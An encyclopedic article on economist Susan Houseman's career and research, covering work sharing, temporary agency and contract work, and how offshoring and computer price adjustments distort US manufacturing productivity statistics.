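# Susan Houseman: the career and research of a labor economist

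## Education, first posts, and research on job security and work sharing

Susan N. Houseman (born 1956) is an American labor economist who studies how firms take on and shed workers and how well official statistics record these changes. She is a senior economist at the W.E. Upjohn Institute for Employment Research, a nonprofit labor research organization in Kalamazoo, Michigan. She has worked there since 1989 and was its research director from 2017 to 2024.

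The institute goes back to the Great Depression. In 1932 W. E. Upjohn, a physician who had founded the drug maker Upjohn Company, provided land where laid-off workers in Kalamazoo could garden or work on a cooperative farm. To continue the effort, he set up the W.E. Upjohn Unemployment Trustee Corporation and donated 1,100 acres and shares in his company to it. This trust founded the research institute in 1945. According to *Vice President and Director of Research*, the Upjohn Institute's prospectus for recruiting Houseman's successor, the endowment was worth about $220 million. The institute draws at most 4 percent of it a year, or roughly $9 million, and spends $22 million a year, so much of the money has to come from elsewhere. Much of the institute's work is outside research. One division runs federal and state job-training programs in southwest Michigan, and another advises the region's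 communities on economic development. Because of the endowment, researchers can often choose a topic without first finding someone to pay for it.

### From Virginia to Kalamazoo

Houseman described her route into economics in a 2006 essay for the newsletter of the American Economic Association's Committee on the Status of Women in the Economics Profession (CSWEP). For much of college she planned to join the US Foreign Service. While spending her third year abroad, studying French and international relations, she realized that she liked neither politics nor foreign languages and that the economic side of international relations interested her instead. She returned to the University of Virginia and filled her senior year with economics courses. Two professors, Ron Warren and Art Snow, urged her to go to graduate school, but it was too late to apply that year, so Warren helped her find a job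 at a consulting firm in Washington, D.C., where she spent two years, mostly evaluating government programs.

Houseman received her doctorate from Harvard in 1985. Houseman (2024) lists the university's David A. Wells Prize for 1985–86, an award for an outstanding economics dissertation, in her curriculum vitae. Her first post was at the University of Maryland's School of Public Affairs, where she rose from assistant to associate professor in four years. She was also a visiting scholar at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, throughout that time.

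Houseman's husband suggested leaving Washington. He was changing jobs, and the openings in his field there would have meant long periods away from home just as the couple were starting a family. After searching together, they moved to Kalamazoo in 1989.

In her essay, she acknowledges that the move meant giving up the prospect of tenure and its security. She also worried about losing touch with academic colleagues, especially in a small city. In the first years, a collaborator at Maryland sent her their data over Bitnet, an early university network, and they exchanged drafts by FedEx. But she had no teaching and little administrative work, and she no longer faced a tenure deadline while raising a toddler and an infant. She objected to the tenure system more for its timing than its workload, since it demands the most of people in the years when they are most likely to have small children.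 After her third child was born, she negotiated shorter hours and reckoned that she still had about as much time for research as many full-time academics.

Houseman argued that working at a policy institute also benefits research. Colleagues there know how government programs run and can write for the officials who run them, whereas an untenured professor would be unwise to spend much time on anything but academic journals. Katharine Abraham, a labor economist who had by then been her co-author for nearly two decades, wrote in her introduction to the group of essays that projects usually have to fit the organization's mission and, at private think tanks, may also have to attract outside money. This constrained Houseman little because her interests matched the institute's. She did not go so far as to recommend such jobs as a general solution to the conflict between work and family.

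### Do job-protection laws stop firms from adjusting?

After leaving Maryland, Houseman continued to study how much of a burden job security laws place on employers. Many European countries require employers to give long notice before a layoff and to pay substantial severance. Critics argue that these laws leave firms with workers they do not need when sales fall. But if firms can cut their use of labor in some other way, the burden may be small.

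Houseman began by studying job security in the steel industry. She published articles on the subject in 1987 and 1988, and Harvard University Press published her first book, *Industrial Restructuring with Job Security: The Case of European Steel*, in 1991. Combining job security with adjustment is difficult in steel because European producers in those years were closing capacity permanently, and shorter hours cannot preserve jobs at a plant that has closed.

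Houseman and Abraham studied the more common case, in which demand falls and later recovers. Abraham had joined the Maryland faculty in 1987. According to The Hamilton Project, an economic policy program at Brookings, she later served two terms as commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the US agency that measures employment, wages, prices and productivity. She and Houseman have continued to work together, including on recent research about independent contractors, self-employed people who sell services to clients.

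The arithmetic behind their comparisons is simple. The total hours of labor a firm uses equal the number of workers times the average hours each one works, so that in logarithms

Δ ln(total hours) = Δ ln(employment) + Δ ln(average hours).

A firm that needs 10 percent less labor can cut jobs by about 10 percent, cut everyone's hours by about 10 percent, or do some of each. Abraham and Houseman compared how much and how quickly employment and hours per worker respond to falling output in different countries. If job protection stopped firms from adjusting their labor, total hours would change much less in countries with strict laws.

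Looking back on this work in *Short-Time Compensation as a Tool to Mitigate Job Loss?* (2013), Abraham and Houseman reported that average hours adjusted substantially more in Germany, France and Belgium than in the United States, and employment correspondingly less. They also studied Japan, first in a 1989 comparison with American practice and then in a 1993 article on women as a buffer in the Japanese economy. A buffer group's jobs come and go so that other workers' jobs can stay steady, a pattern that is easy to miss in a national average.

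The clearest evidence against the critics comes from a paper in which Houseman and Abraham compared manufacturing in the United States and Germany. They found that in the short run American employers responded to a shock in demand mainly by changing the number of workers, and German employers mainly by changing hours per worker, but the overall adjustment of labor was generally similar. They found little evidence that firms in either country were piling up unsold goods while they waited for demand to return. These are short-run results for one sector, and countries differ in much besides their dismissal laws. Still, a similar fall in total hours is hard to reconcile with the claim that German firms could not adjust.

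Much of the German adjustment depended on public unemployment insurance, which has paid partial benefits to workers on reduced hours since the 1920s. Houseman and Abraham judged these benefits very important for adjusting hours in the short run. They therefore concluded that strong job security can be compatible with flexible staffing if institutions support it.

In *Job Security in America*, published by Brookings in 1993, Abraham and Houseman used this work to advise the United States. The recession that began in 1990 had made layoffs a public concern, and they asked whether American workers could have more secure jobs without burdening their employers. The book mainly recommends changes to unemployment insurance that would make employers bear more of the cost of their layoffs and expand benefits for workers on short hours. Abraham and Houseman also linked German job security to the country's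 worker training system, and favored policies to encourage more training by American firms.

### Work sharing in the United States

Work sharing means cutting everyone's hours instead of laying some workers off, with partial unemployment benefits for the lost hours. The US Department of Labor calls it short-time compensation. Suppose a firm with 50 employees on a five-day week needs 20 percent less labor. It can either lay off 10 people or put all 50 on a four-day week. With the four-day week, according to a University of Maryland note on Abraham's research, each worker receives 80 percent of normal pay plus 20 percent of the unemployment benefit they would get if laid off.

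As an illustration, if the wage is $1,000 a week and the full unemployment benefit is $400, then under the layoff 40 people keep $1,000 and 10 drop to $400, while under work sharing all 50 receive $880. The firm pays $40,000 in wages either way, and the unemployment fund pays $4,000 either way, so in this example the only difference is who bears the loss. In practice, the two options can cost a firm different amounts. An employer who shares work keeps paying for 50 people's health insurance instead of 40, and a 2012 federal law requires it to maintain health and pension benefits in full. But layoffs tend to fall on junior, lower-paid staff, so an equal cut in everyone's hours may save more in wages, and the firm avoids hiring and training replacements when business returns.

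American employers nonetheless chose layoffs, which Abraham and Houseman blamed partly on the design of unemployment insurance. Under a system called experience rating, employers whose workers draw more benefits later pay higher insurance taxes. But employers repay these benefits over several years without interest, and each state sets a maximum tax rate, so a firm already at the maximum may pay nothing extra for another layoff. In a state without partial benefits, unemployment insurance therefore subsidizes layoffs but gives nothing to a worker who loses one day of work a week.

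The history of work sharing also discouraged its use. In the early 1930s employers imposed it unilaterally, often leaving workers with poverty-level pay, and it fell out of favor as unions won seniority rules. California revived it with a law in 1978 and another 19 states followed, though three later dropped their programs. No state added a permanent program between 1994 and 2009, partly because it was unclear what federal law allowed.

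### The Great Recession as a test

Seventeen states had work-sharing programs when the Great Recession began in December 2007, and Abraham and Houseman used the differences between states to look for an effect. They took monthly figures from 2005 through 2009 for manufacturing production workers in 45 states and Puerto Rico. They estimated how much of each year-to-year change in total hours came from employment and how much from average hours. They let that split differ for each work-sharing state, and between the years before the recession and the years during it.

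In eight of the 17 states with a program, manufacturers relied significantly more on shorter hours during the recession than manufacturers in states without one. There was no significant difference in the other nine. Before the recession, any difference was in the opposite direction, so the pattern was not a long-standing one.

The authors did not treat this as proof that the programs caused the difference, and they checked whether enough people had taken part to explain it. They counted five workers on a 20 percent cut in hours as one full-time equivalent. Participation in the 17 states averaged about 4,500 full-time equivalents in 2008 and 22,000 in 2009. The 2009 figure equaled less than 1 percent of the decline in private-sector jobs in those states, but nearly 5 percent of the decline in manufacturing production jobs. The share of the manufacturing decline was 16 percent in Connecticut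 and 23 percent in Rhode Island, where the state labor department promoted the program hard. Work sharing may well have mattered in the factories of a few states, but it was too small to have much effect nationally.

Abraham and Houseman calculated that if every state had used work sharing as heavily as Rhode Island did, about 220,000 full-time equivalents would have been on the program in 2009. At German or Italian rates, the number would have approached one million, and as many as one in eight of the roughly 8 million jobs that the recession destroyed might have survived. The one-in-eight figure is an upper limit, because it counts every full-time equivalent on the program as a job saved, although some firms would have kept their workers anyway. It also assumes participation about 45 times the observed level, with American employers behaving like German ones without being subject to German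 law. Abraham and Houseman themselves attribute part of the low American use to the absence of strong employment protection, which makes layoffs an easy option.

### The Iowa and Oregon trial

Employers may also make little use of work sharing because they have never heard of the program. The Department of Labor funded a test of this explanation, with Houseman as principal investigator. Iowa and Oregon each promoted work sharing for 12 months, starting in fall 2014. In Iowa and in Portland, the researchers randomly assigned employers to receive the information or not. Elsewhere in Oregon, they compared groups without randomizing. The outreach was modest. Iowa employers in the treatment group received two mailings and an extra sheet with their annual tax notice.

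In *Demonstration and Evaluation of the Short-Time Compensation Program in Iowa and Oregon*, Houseman, Bennici and colleagues (2017) estimated that the campaigns raised awareness among the targeted employers by 15 to 30 percentage points. Adoption of work-sharing plans rose by an estimated 58 to 100 percent in Oregon but did not rise in Iowa. The researchers thought the lack of increase in Iowa was probably due in part to the strong local economy, since firms with plenty of work don't need to cut hours.

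The Oregon result is good evidence that not knowing about the program holds employers back, though sign-ups doubled from a very low base and remained low. The result also doesn't show whether each new plan saves jobs. Most past users told the researchers that they liked the program and did not find its costs a barrier, but these employers had chosen to take part, so their views are little evidence about the firms that had not. The researchers also found that some states run their unemployment insurance on outdated computer systems, an obstacle that mailings cannot remove.

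### The 2020 articles

After the COVID-19 pandemic reached the United States, Abraham and Houseman argued for work sharing in *Politico* on March 18, 2020. By then 26 states, with about 70 percent of the workforce, had a program. In *Shared-Work Programs Can Ease the Coronavirus’s Economic Impact*, their summary of the piece, they called on those states to tell employers about their programs, on the remaining states to adopt one quickly, and on the federal government to subsidize them all. They made an exception for businesses under orders to close, which had no hours left to share. In May they made the argument again in the *Wall Street Journal*, in *Since Work Is Rare, It’s Time to Share* (Abraham and Houseman 2020). Joe Biden's presidential campaign cited Houseman's research on the European programs in its plan to expand work sharing.

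In the CARES Act, the relief law of March 2020, Congress reimbursed states with work-sharing programs for the full cost of benefits and offered half the cost to states without one. Gilarsky, Nunn and Parsons (2020), in *What is work sharing and how can it help the labor market?*, noted that this went further than an earlier proposal by Abraham and Houseman, under which the federal government would pay half the cost whenever high unemployment triggered extended benefits in a state. The CARES Act funding was temporary, but the earlier proposal would also, among other permanent changes, have required every state to offer a program and banned state rules that tax work-sharing employers more heavily than employers who lay people off.

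In the week ending March 28, 2020, only about 25,000 people received work-sharing benefits, or 0.3 percent of the more than 8.2 million people claiming unemployment benefits. The new law was only days old, so the figure can't be used to judge the subsidy, but it does show how few employers had a work-sharing plan in place when the layoffs started.

### Does work sharing prop up failing firms?

Economists commonly object that all such programs pay workers to stay in firms that ought to shrink. Someone working four days a week at a declining plant may put off looking for a job at a growing one. Abraham and Houseman call this perhaps the most compelling argument against work sharing, but they reply that in a recession, firms that want to hire have plenty of applicants, so a worker who stays put is not holding a growing firm back. They concede that this argument weakens as the economy recovers,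 and they advise more caution then. The programs are also limited by their own rules, since most states cap a plan at six or 12 months and the benefits usually raise an employer's later taxes just as layoffs would.

Calavrezo, Duhautois and Walkoviak, however, found that French establishments that used short-time benefits also laid off more workers and were later more likely to close. Abraham and Houseman suspect that these establishments already differed from others in ways the data did not capture. That is plausible, since firms in trouble have the most reason to apply, and it would mean that the benefits did not necessarily cause the layoffs. But if troubled firms are the most likely applicants, some of the money will go to firms that fail anyway, and the case for work sharing has to rest on the jobs it saves in the others.

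## Research on temporary agency and contract work

Firms can avoid hiring permanent employees by, for example, using a temporary help agency, which employs workers and assigns them to client businesses. In the mid-1990s, Houseman began to study why American employers do this and what happens to the workers they bring in.

### Why employers use temporary and on-call workers

The BLS first tried to count such workers in February 1995 by adding questions to the monthly household survey. But households cannot explain an employer's choices, so the Upjohn Institute sponsored a national telephone survey of 550 establishments with at least five employees. The survey covered agency temporaries, short-term hires, regular part-timers, on-call workers (such as substitute teachers) and contract workers.

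Houseman's *New Institute Survey on Flexible Staffing Arrangements* (1997) reported that 78 percent of the establishments surveyed used at least one flexible staffing arrangement, not counting part-time work. Most used temporary workers on a small scale. Agency temporaries added only 1.5 percent to regular employment at any one time, but companies created seven or eight times that many agency jobs over a year because each job was so short.

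Employers most often said that they needed cover for a changing workload or absent staff. Twenty-one percent of those with agency temporaries, and 15 percent of those with part-timers, said that screening candidates for regular positions was an important reason for using them. Few named savings on wages and benefits. Yet when asked separately about hourly costs, many said that these workers cost less than regular employees in similar positions.

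| Type of worker | Employers who called wage and benefit savings important | Employers who reported lower hourly pay and benefit costs | Employers who offered these workers health insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency temporaries | 12% | 38% | – |
| Short-term hires | under 10% | 59% | 10% |
| Regular part-timers | 21% | 63% | 39% |
| On-call workers | under 10% | 73% | 13% |

*Percentages are of the employers who used each type of worker. An agency, not its client, decides on benefits for temporaries.*

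Most of the savings came from benefits. Houseman (1999), in *Testimony before the Working Group on the Benefit Implications of the Growth*, noted that 62 percent of employers using agency temporaries paid the agency more per hour than a regular worker's wage, but only 19 percent paid more than the wage and benefits together. Nearly all the employers that gave short-term, part-time or on-call workers little health coverage offered it to their full-time staff, so the gap in coverage did not come from these workers being concentrated in firms without benefits.

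Federal law helps explain the pattern. To get favorable tax treatment for a pension plan, an employer must cover 70 percent of its employees below the highly paid group. But the rules apply only to employees who work at least 1,000 hours a year, and agency temporaries are legally the agency's employees. A company can therefore limit good benefits to some workers by hiring the others through an agency or for fewer than 1,000 hours a year. Consistent with this, establishments that offered full-time staff both a pension and health insurance used most of these arrangements more. Houseman acknowledged another possible reason, that an employer with costly benefits has more to lose from a bad hire and so may want a longer trial.

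Houseman's published article on the survey, *Why Employers Use Flexible Staffing Arrangements* (2001), concluded that savings on benefits were an important factor in the use of most of these arrangements. The evidence is indirect, since an employer can save money on a worker it hired for some other reason. Houseman had told the Department of Labor's working group that it would be misleading to call savings the main motive. In some jobs, agency workers cost employers more. *The Role of Temporary Help Employment in Tight Labor Markets* (Houseman, Kalleberg and Erickcek, 2001) examined hospitals and auto suppliers in the 1990s, when workers were scarce. For highly skilled jobs, the cases fit the view that employers paid agencies substantially more to fill vacancies without raising existing employees' wages.

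The working group had also heard that the phenomenon was small, because the BLS counted few "contingent" workers. Houseman objected that the BLS definition covered only people who did not expect their jobs to last. In 1997 the definition excluded 43 percent of agency temporaries, whose hours and pay depend on the next assignment. Only 7 percent of agency temporaries had health insurance through their employer, compared with 73 percent of regular full-time workers, and more than half of the temporaries were uninsured.

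Poor benefits would matter less if a temporary job usually led to a permanent one. Most people in temporary jobs wanted permanent work, but relatively few employers in the survey said they often moved such workers into regular positions.

### Detroit's Work First program

Welfare agencies had a strong interest in whether temporary jobs led to better ones. After the 1996 welfare reform, temporary help agencies employed between 15 and 40 percent of the former recipients who found work in the states researchers had examined, although the industry accounted for less than 3 percent of national employment. Houseman and David Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied how these jobs affected the people who took them.

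Comparing the later earnings of people who took different kinds of jobs would be misleading, because the people differ in other ways too. Someone who gets a permanent job may already have had more skill or better references. Someone who takes a temporary job may be more able or determined than someone who finds no job, which would make temporary work look helpful even if it did no good. Records of age, schooling and past earnings capture only part of these differences.

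Autor and Houseman (2010), in *Do Temporary-Help Jobs Improve Labor Market Outcomes for Low-Skilled Workers?*, avoided this problem by studying Detroit's welfare-to-work program, Work First. The program required most applicants for cash assistance to look for a job, and paid outside organizations, mostly nonprofits, to help them find one. Where two or three of these contractors served the same district, the city sent new clients to each in turn, so a client's contractor depended on the date of application and not on the client's abilities. Some contractors placed many clients with temporary help agencies, while others favored "direct-hire" jobs, in which workers are on the payroll of the business where they work. The contractors had no long-run earnings records, and in interviews they disagreed about whether temporary jobs were useful.

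The relationship that Autor and Houseman wanted to estimate was, in simplified form,

later earnings = a + b × (direct-hire placement) + c × (temporary placement) + personal differences

An ordinary regression can mislead because clients' personal differences affect their placements as well as their earnings. Autor and Houseman therefore used only the variation in placements that came from the contractor, a method called instrumental variables. Suppose contractor A finds direct-hire jobs for 50 of every 100 clients and contractor B for 40, while their rates of temporary placement are the same. If A's clients later earn an average of $49 more per quarter than B's, the 10 extra placements account for $4,900 across 100 people, or $490 for each placement. Comparing contractors with different rates of temporary placement gives the effect of temporary jobs in the same way.

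The method fails if contractors affect earnings other than through their placement rates, for example by providing better training. Detroit's contractors had little opportunity to do so, since they gave a fairly standard one-week orientation and then concentrated on finding jobs, and all clients had the same access to help with child care and transportation. Autor and Houseman tested for such effects and found that differences in placement rates fully accounted for the differences in outcomes among contractors' clients.

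Autor and Houseman used state payroll records to follow more than 37,000 spells in Detroit's Work First program that began between late 1999 and early 2003. One in five jobs that clients obtained was with a temporary help agency. Over the next seven quarters, a direct-hire placement raised earnings by $493 per quarter, about 50 percent above the baseline for this very low-paid group. It also raised the chance of being employed in a given quarter by 15 percentage points, or about a third. Temporary placements did not improve either outcome and may have made both worse. The estimates were precise enough to rule out even a moderate benefit.

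Most of the gain from a direct-hire placement came from one continuous job, either the original one or a stable job that it led to. Temporary placements led to more temporary work, which crowded out direct-hire employment. Clients placed in temporary jobs also held more jobs at once and spent less time in their longest one. These findings contradict the common view in welfare policy that any job is better than no job.

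The Detroit finding also contradicted nearly all the earlier American and European studies, which had found that temporary help jobs benefited workers. Autor and Houseman's ordinary regressions gave results close to those of the earlier studies, so unusual clients in Detroit cannot explain the disagreement. Earlier researchers may not have fully controlled for differences between people who took temporary jobs and those who did not. Or both findings may be right, but about different workers. The Detroit method measures the effect on people whose placement depended on which contractor they were assigned, and someone who would have taken a temporary job under any contractor might still have gained from it. The people whose placement would change are the relevant group for an official deciding whether a program should use agencies more or less.

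The results apply most directly to welfare programs that push people quickly into work. They come from one city over a few years, with less than two years of follow-up, and are poor evidence about skilled workers who choose agency work.

Because an average gain can hide large differences between workers, Autor, Houseman and Kerr (2016) returned to the Detroit data in *The Effect of Work First Job Placements on the Distribution of Earnings* to estimate how placements changed earnings at low, middle and high points of the distribution. Neither temporary-help nor direct-hire placements had a significant effect on the lowest earnings in this already poor group, but direct-hire placements raised earnings considerably in the upper part of the distribution.

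### Factory workers counted in another industry

Agency work also distorts the statistics on the industries that use it. A temporary worker on an assembly line is an employee of the agency, so official figures count that worker in services, not manufacturing. Houseman studied the size of this problem with Matthew Dey and Anne Polivka, economists at the BLS.

Suppose a factory's 100 employees make 1,000 units a week, or 10 each. If the factory replaces 10 of them with agency workers and output stays the same, measured factory employment falls to 90 and measured output per factory worker rises to 11.1, although 100 people are still making the 1,000 units. If demand later falls by 10 percent and the factory stops using agency workers, 90 people make 900 units. Actual output per worker is still 10, but the measured figure falls from 11.1 to 10, and measured factory employment stays at 90.

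The number of agency workers assigned to manufacturers is difficult to measure because employer surveys do not collect information on where agencies send their workers. Household surveys include too few agency workers, and about half of those included initially name the client as their employer. Dey, Houseman and Polivka (2006), in *Manufacturers' Outsourcing to Employment Services*, combined the two sources. They took the number of staffing-industry workers in each occupation from a large BLS survey of employers and multiplied it by the share of agency workers in that occupation who reported in the household survey that they were assigned to a manufacturer. This share was 85.5 percent for production workers and 19.3 percent for office staff. The method assumes that the shares stay constant over time, and tests broadly supported this assumption for the main occupations from 1995 to 2005.

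Houseman and her coauthors estimated that the number of staffing agency workers in factories rose from about 419,000 in 1989 to more than 1.4 million in 2000. Official manufacturing employment fell by 4.1 percent over those years, but with these workers included it rose by 1.4 percent. The shift added half a percentage point a year to the growth of measured output per worker, about 14 percent of the total. The effect reversed in the 2001 downturn, when factories cut agency workers first and the statistics understated productivity growth by 1.2 points. Even with agency workers included, factory jobs fell steeply after 2000, and Houseman went on to study the causes separately.

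Economists' standard remedy is multifactor productivity, which compares output with all inputs, including purchased services. This measure is accurate only if the statistics assign those services to the industries that bought them. For 1997, government tables assigned 5 percent of the staffing industry's output to manufacturing, but Dey and colleagues estimated that 36 percent of the industry's workers were in manufacturing.

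The published article, *Manufacturers' Outsourcing to Staffing Services* (Dey, Houseman and Polivka 2012), extended the estimates to 2009. Staffing services added 2.3 percent to manufacturing employment in 1989 and 9.2 percent in 2006. Manufacturers' use of these services made official factory employment look steadier than it was and made measured productivity more erratic.

### The 2025 estimates

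*The Rise of the Contract Workforce in U.S. Manufacturing* (Dey and Houseman 2025) improved the method and covered 1990 to 2018. It focused on production and material-moving workers, who make up about 60 percent of manufacturers' own employees. Staffing agencies are the only industry that supplies many contract workers in these jobs, and they serve nearby clients. Dey and Houseman therefore divided the agency workers in each occupation and local area among the industries there, in proportion to each industry's own employees in that occupation.

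This method could understate the trend if manufacturers rely on agencies more heavily than other employers, because every job a factory outsources also shrinks its assigned share. A second method, which estimated each industry's need for labor from occupations that are rarely outsourced, gave nearly identical results from 2006 onward.

Contract workers made up 1.7 percent of the factory workforce in these occupations in 1990, between 5 and 6 percent in 1997 and 10.0 percent at the peak in 2015. Manufacturers' own employment in the same occupations fell by 27.6 percent from 1990 to 2018; with contract workers included, the decline was 21.4 percent. The difference of 6.2 points is more than 22 percent of the recorded decline. Measured from 1997, when employment peaked, outsourcing to agencies explains only about 10 percent of the decline. Its share is larger over the whole period because so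 much of the outsourcing happened in the 1990s, before employment began to fall. The 1990 figure is the least reliable because the data for that year required a cruder method.

In 2018 contract workers held 23 percent of core factory jobs in Grand Rapids, Michigan, compared with 7.7 percent in Detroit. Many people regard Grand Rapids as a model of industrial recovery, and it was one of the few metropolitan areas where manufacturers had more employees than in 1990. Dey and Houseman pointed out that when cities offer companies large subsidies to build a factory, the usual calculations overstate the benefit to the local economy if many of the promised jobs turn out to be with staffing agencies.

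Outsourcing can also make a workforce look more skilled. Factories mostly contract out their low-skill jobs, so the average skill of the remaining employees rises even if none of them has learned anything. In an earlier draft, *The Rise of the Contract Workforce in U.S. Manufacturing and Its Implications*, Dey and Houseman (2022) ranked occupations by their average wage in 2000 and estimated that this effect accounted for 19 percent of the small growth in skills in core factory jobs from 2000 to 2019.

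### A wider agenda on outsourcing

Factory work is one case of domestic outsourcing, in which a business buys work from another firm or contractor in the same country instead of using its own employees. Hotels, hospitals and banks may also contract out cleaning or computer support. In 2016 Houseman, Annette Bernhardt, Rosemary Batt and Eileen Appelbaum prepared a research agenda on the subject for the Department of Labor. There was little evidence on how much work firms contract out or how this affects job quality, and the agenda set out the open questions and the data that might answer them. The Outsourcing Research Network followed. Houseman's factory estimates with Dey fill part of the gap in evidence by linking contract workers to the industries that use them, but they leave out independent contractors and do not yet show whether the workers would have earned more as the factory's own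 employees.

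## Research on offshoring, productivity statistics and lost manufacturing jobs

US manufacturing employment peaked at more than 19 million in 1979. Manufacturers shed 1.4 million jobs in the 1980s, mostly in metals, textiles and clothing, and far fewer in the 1990s. They cut 3.4 million jobs, or 20 percent, between 2000 and 2007, and by 2016 the loss since 2000 was nearly 5 million. Yet until the Great Recession, according to official figures, inflation-adjusted factory output grew almost as fast as output in the private sector as a whole. Many economists concluded that factories were making more with fewer people because they had automated. Houseman has argued since the mid-2000s that these economists misread the statistics.

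Houseman (2018), in *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment*, set out the arithmetic behind the automation view. Labor productivity is output per hour worked or, in her calculation, per worker. If each term compares manufacturing with the whole private sector, then

shortfall in job growth = shortfall in output growth + lead in productivity growth

Suppose output grows 3 percent a year in both factories and the private sector as a whole, but productivity grows 4 percent in factories and 1 percent overall. Employment then falls about 1 percent a year in factories and rises about 2 percent overall, and productivity accounts for the whole difference in employment growth.

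Even so, higher productivity does not have to destroy jobs. It lowers prices, and cheaper goods can attract enough extra buyers to keep everyone at work. The automation view therefore also assumes that people buy only a little more when goods get cheaper, as they do with food, which is why its supporters often compare factories with farms.

### Offshoring bias

Houseman first questioned the productivity figures because of offshoring, the replacement of domestic production or inputs with foreign ones. In *Outsourcing, Offshoring, and Productivity Measurement in Manufacturing* (Houseman 2006), published as an article the next year, she warned that US statistics measured offshoring poorly. She added that even when savings from cheap foreign labor are measured correctly, they count as productivity gains, although no American worker or machine has become more efficient.

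She was looking for a way to estimate the size of the error, as she told Joe Mahon in *Susan Houseman on measuring manufacturing productivity* (2012), an interview for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Three Federal Reserve economists, Christopher Kurz, Paul Lengermann and Benjamin Mandel, had detailed data on the inputs that manufacturers bought abroad, and she began working with them.

The error arises from the way statisticians build a price index, a measure of price change that turns spending in dollars into quantities. The BLS follows the price of an imported item at the same importer and the price of a domestic item at the same producer. When a buyer leaves a domestic supplier for a cheaper foreign one, neither seller can report what the buyer saved. Houseman, Kurz and colleagues (2010), in *Offshoring and the State of American Manufacturing*, gave the example of drug companies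 that pay an American supplier $10 an ounce for a chemical. A Chinese supplier offers it at $6 and wins 30 percent of the market. The average price falls from $10 to $8.80, but both suppliers' own prices stay the same, so the index does not move. Using a formula by the economists Erwin Diewert and Alice Nakamura, the authors calculated the error as

bias = (1 + measured inflation) × market share gained × discount = 1 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 12 percent

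If the drug companies use 100 ounces throughout, their bill drops from $1,000 to $880. Because the fall in price isn't recorded, they appear to have bought only 88 ounces and made the same drugs from less material. This raises measured productivity and real value added, which is an industry's output minus purchased inputs, adjusted for price changes. Houseman gave Mahon a simpler example, in which a carmaker switches to Mexican tires at half the price and the statistics make it look as though a car needs only two tires.

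Imports made up under 17 percent of manufacturers' materials in 1997 and 25 percent in 2007, and much of the growth came from China. No one had comprehensive data on the discounts, so Houseman and colleagues tried several assumptions, drawn from case studies, press reports and the BLS's own records of import prices. They estimated that official methods overstated growth in manufacturing's multifactor productivity by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year from 1997 to 2007. The methods also overstated growth in real value added, measured at about 3 percent a year, by an estimated 0.2 to 0.5 points. Outside the computer industry, the bias may have accounted for between a fifth and a half of the growth in value added.

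These results depend heavily on the discounts, and some of the price difference may reflect lower-quality parts. The differences were smaller but still sizable among importers that seemed to be switching suppliers for a specific product. However, the estimates leave out imported machinery and services, which probably added to the bias. The four published the work as *Offshoring Bias in U.S. Manufacturing* (Houseman, Kurz and colleagues 2011).

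Reinsdorf and Yuskavage (2014) tested the idea with consumer prices in *Offshoring, Sourcing Substitution Bias and the Measurement of US Import Prices*, a paper for the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that compiles US output statistics. If import price figures miss savings that shoppers eventually receive, they should rise faster than consumer prices for the same goods. The gap was 0.6 points a year for clothing and textiles and 1.2 points for durable goods, though part of the durable-goods figure probably had other causes. The gap was near zero for nondurable goods, whose sources had changed little. Houseman's argument predicts this pattern. Reinsdorf and Yuskavage estimated that the bias may have accounted for a tenth of reported multifactor productivity growth in US private business.

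Houseman pursued the subject with the economist Michael Mandel (not Benjamin Mandel). In 2011 they wrote "Not All Productivity Gains Are the Same" for the consulting firm McKinsey, and in 2015 they edited *Measuring Globalization*, a two-volume collection on how trade distorts economic statistics. Michael Mandel had also estimated, with Diana Carew, how much import growth biased the figures for the whole economy.

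### The computer effect

Manufacturing still grows by 2.5 percent a year or more after correcting for offshoring, so this bias alone cannot refute the automation view. Houseman's stronger argument concerns computers. She developed it with Timothy Bartik, an Upjohn Institute colleague who studies local labor markets, and Timothy Sturgeon, who studies global supply chains at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She and Bartik had earlier edited *A Future of Good Jobs?* (2008), which includes a chapter by her and Abraham on removing barriers to work for older Americans.

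Suppose 50 workers make 1,000 computers and sell them for $1,000 each. The next year the same workers make 1,000 faster computers. Buyers would pay 15 percent more for these, but competition holds the price at $1,000. Government statisticians count 100 of the new computers as 115 of the old ones. Revenue is still $1 million, but real output and output per worker have both risen by 15 percent, even though the factory made the same number of computers and automated no jobs.

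*Measuring Manufacturing* (Houseman, Bartik and Sturgeon, 2015), a chapter in the collection Houseman edited with Michael Mandel, shows how much such price adjustments affect manufacturing's total growth. From 1997 to 2007, real value added in computers and electronics grew by 22 percent a year. The industry made up only 10 to 13 percent of manufacturing, but at a weight of 11 percent, its growth would add about 2.4 percentage points a year to the sector's rate. Manufacturing as a whole grew by 3.6 percent a year, faster than the economy's 2.9 percent, but without computers and electronics it grew by 1.2 percent. According to IndustryWeek's *No, American Manufacturing Isn't Really Booming*, the industry's value added had risen 45 percent since 1997 in current dollars and 699 percent after price adjustment.

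In 2018 Houseman extended the comparison back to 1947, removing computers from both manufacturing and the private sector.

| Period | Manufacturing growth as a share of private-sector growth | The same, without computers |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 99% | 94% |
| 1979–2000 | 97% | 45% |
| 2000–2016 | 63% | 12% |

*Growth is in output adjusted for price changes.*

Houseman and colleagues reported that the US share of the world's personal computer assembly fell from 12 percent in 2001 to about 5 percent in 2012. The US share of semiconductor capacity fell from 19 percent in 2000 to 13 percent in 2013 because Asian plants expanded much faster than American ones. Companies often kept design at home and moved production to Asia.

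The distorted totals can also mislead researchers. Houseman, Bartik and Sturgeon estimated how much a state's factory employment grows when national demand for its products rises. They predicted each state's growth from its mix of industries and each industry's national growth, a method widely known as a Bartik instrument because of Bartik's earlier work. In a sample without Alaska, Hawaii and the District of Columbia, a 1 percent rise in output raised employment by only 0.08 percent, statistically indistinguishable from zero. When they excluded the computer industry, the figure was 0.69 percent. An official who relied on the first estimate would wrongly conclude that helping manufacturers creates no jobs.

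Removing a sector's fastest-growing industry always makes the rest look weaker. Houseman accepts that better computers are worth more and says the statistical agencies are right to adjust for quality. Computers belong in the total when measuring how much American factories' products are worth to buyers, but the figures without computers are the better guide to whether machines replaced workers in most factories. Houseman, Bartik and Sturgeon asked the agencies to publish figures both with and without computers.

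### Trade and automation in the 2018 paper

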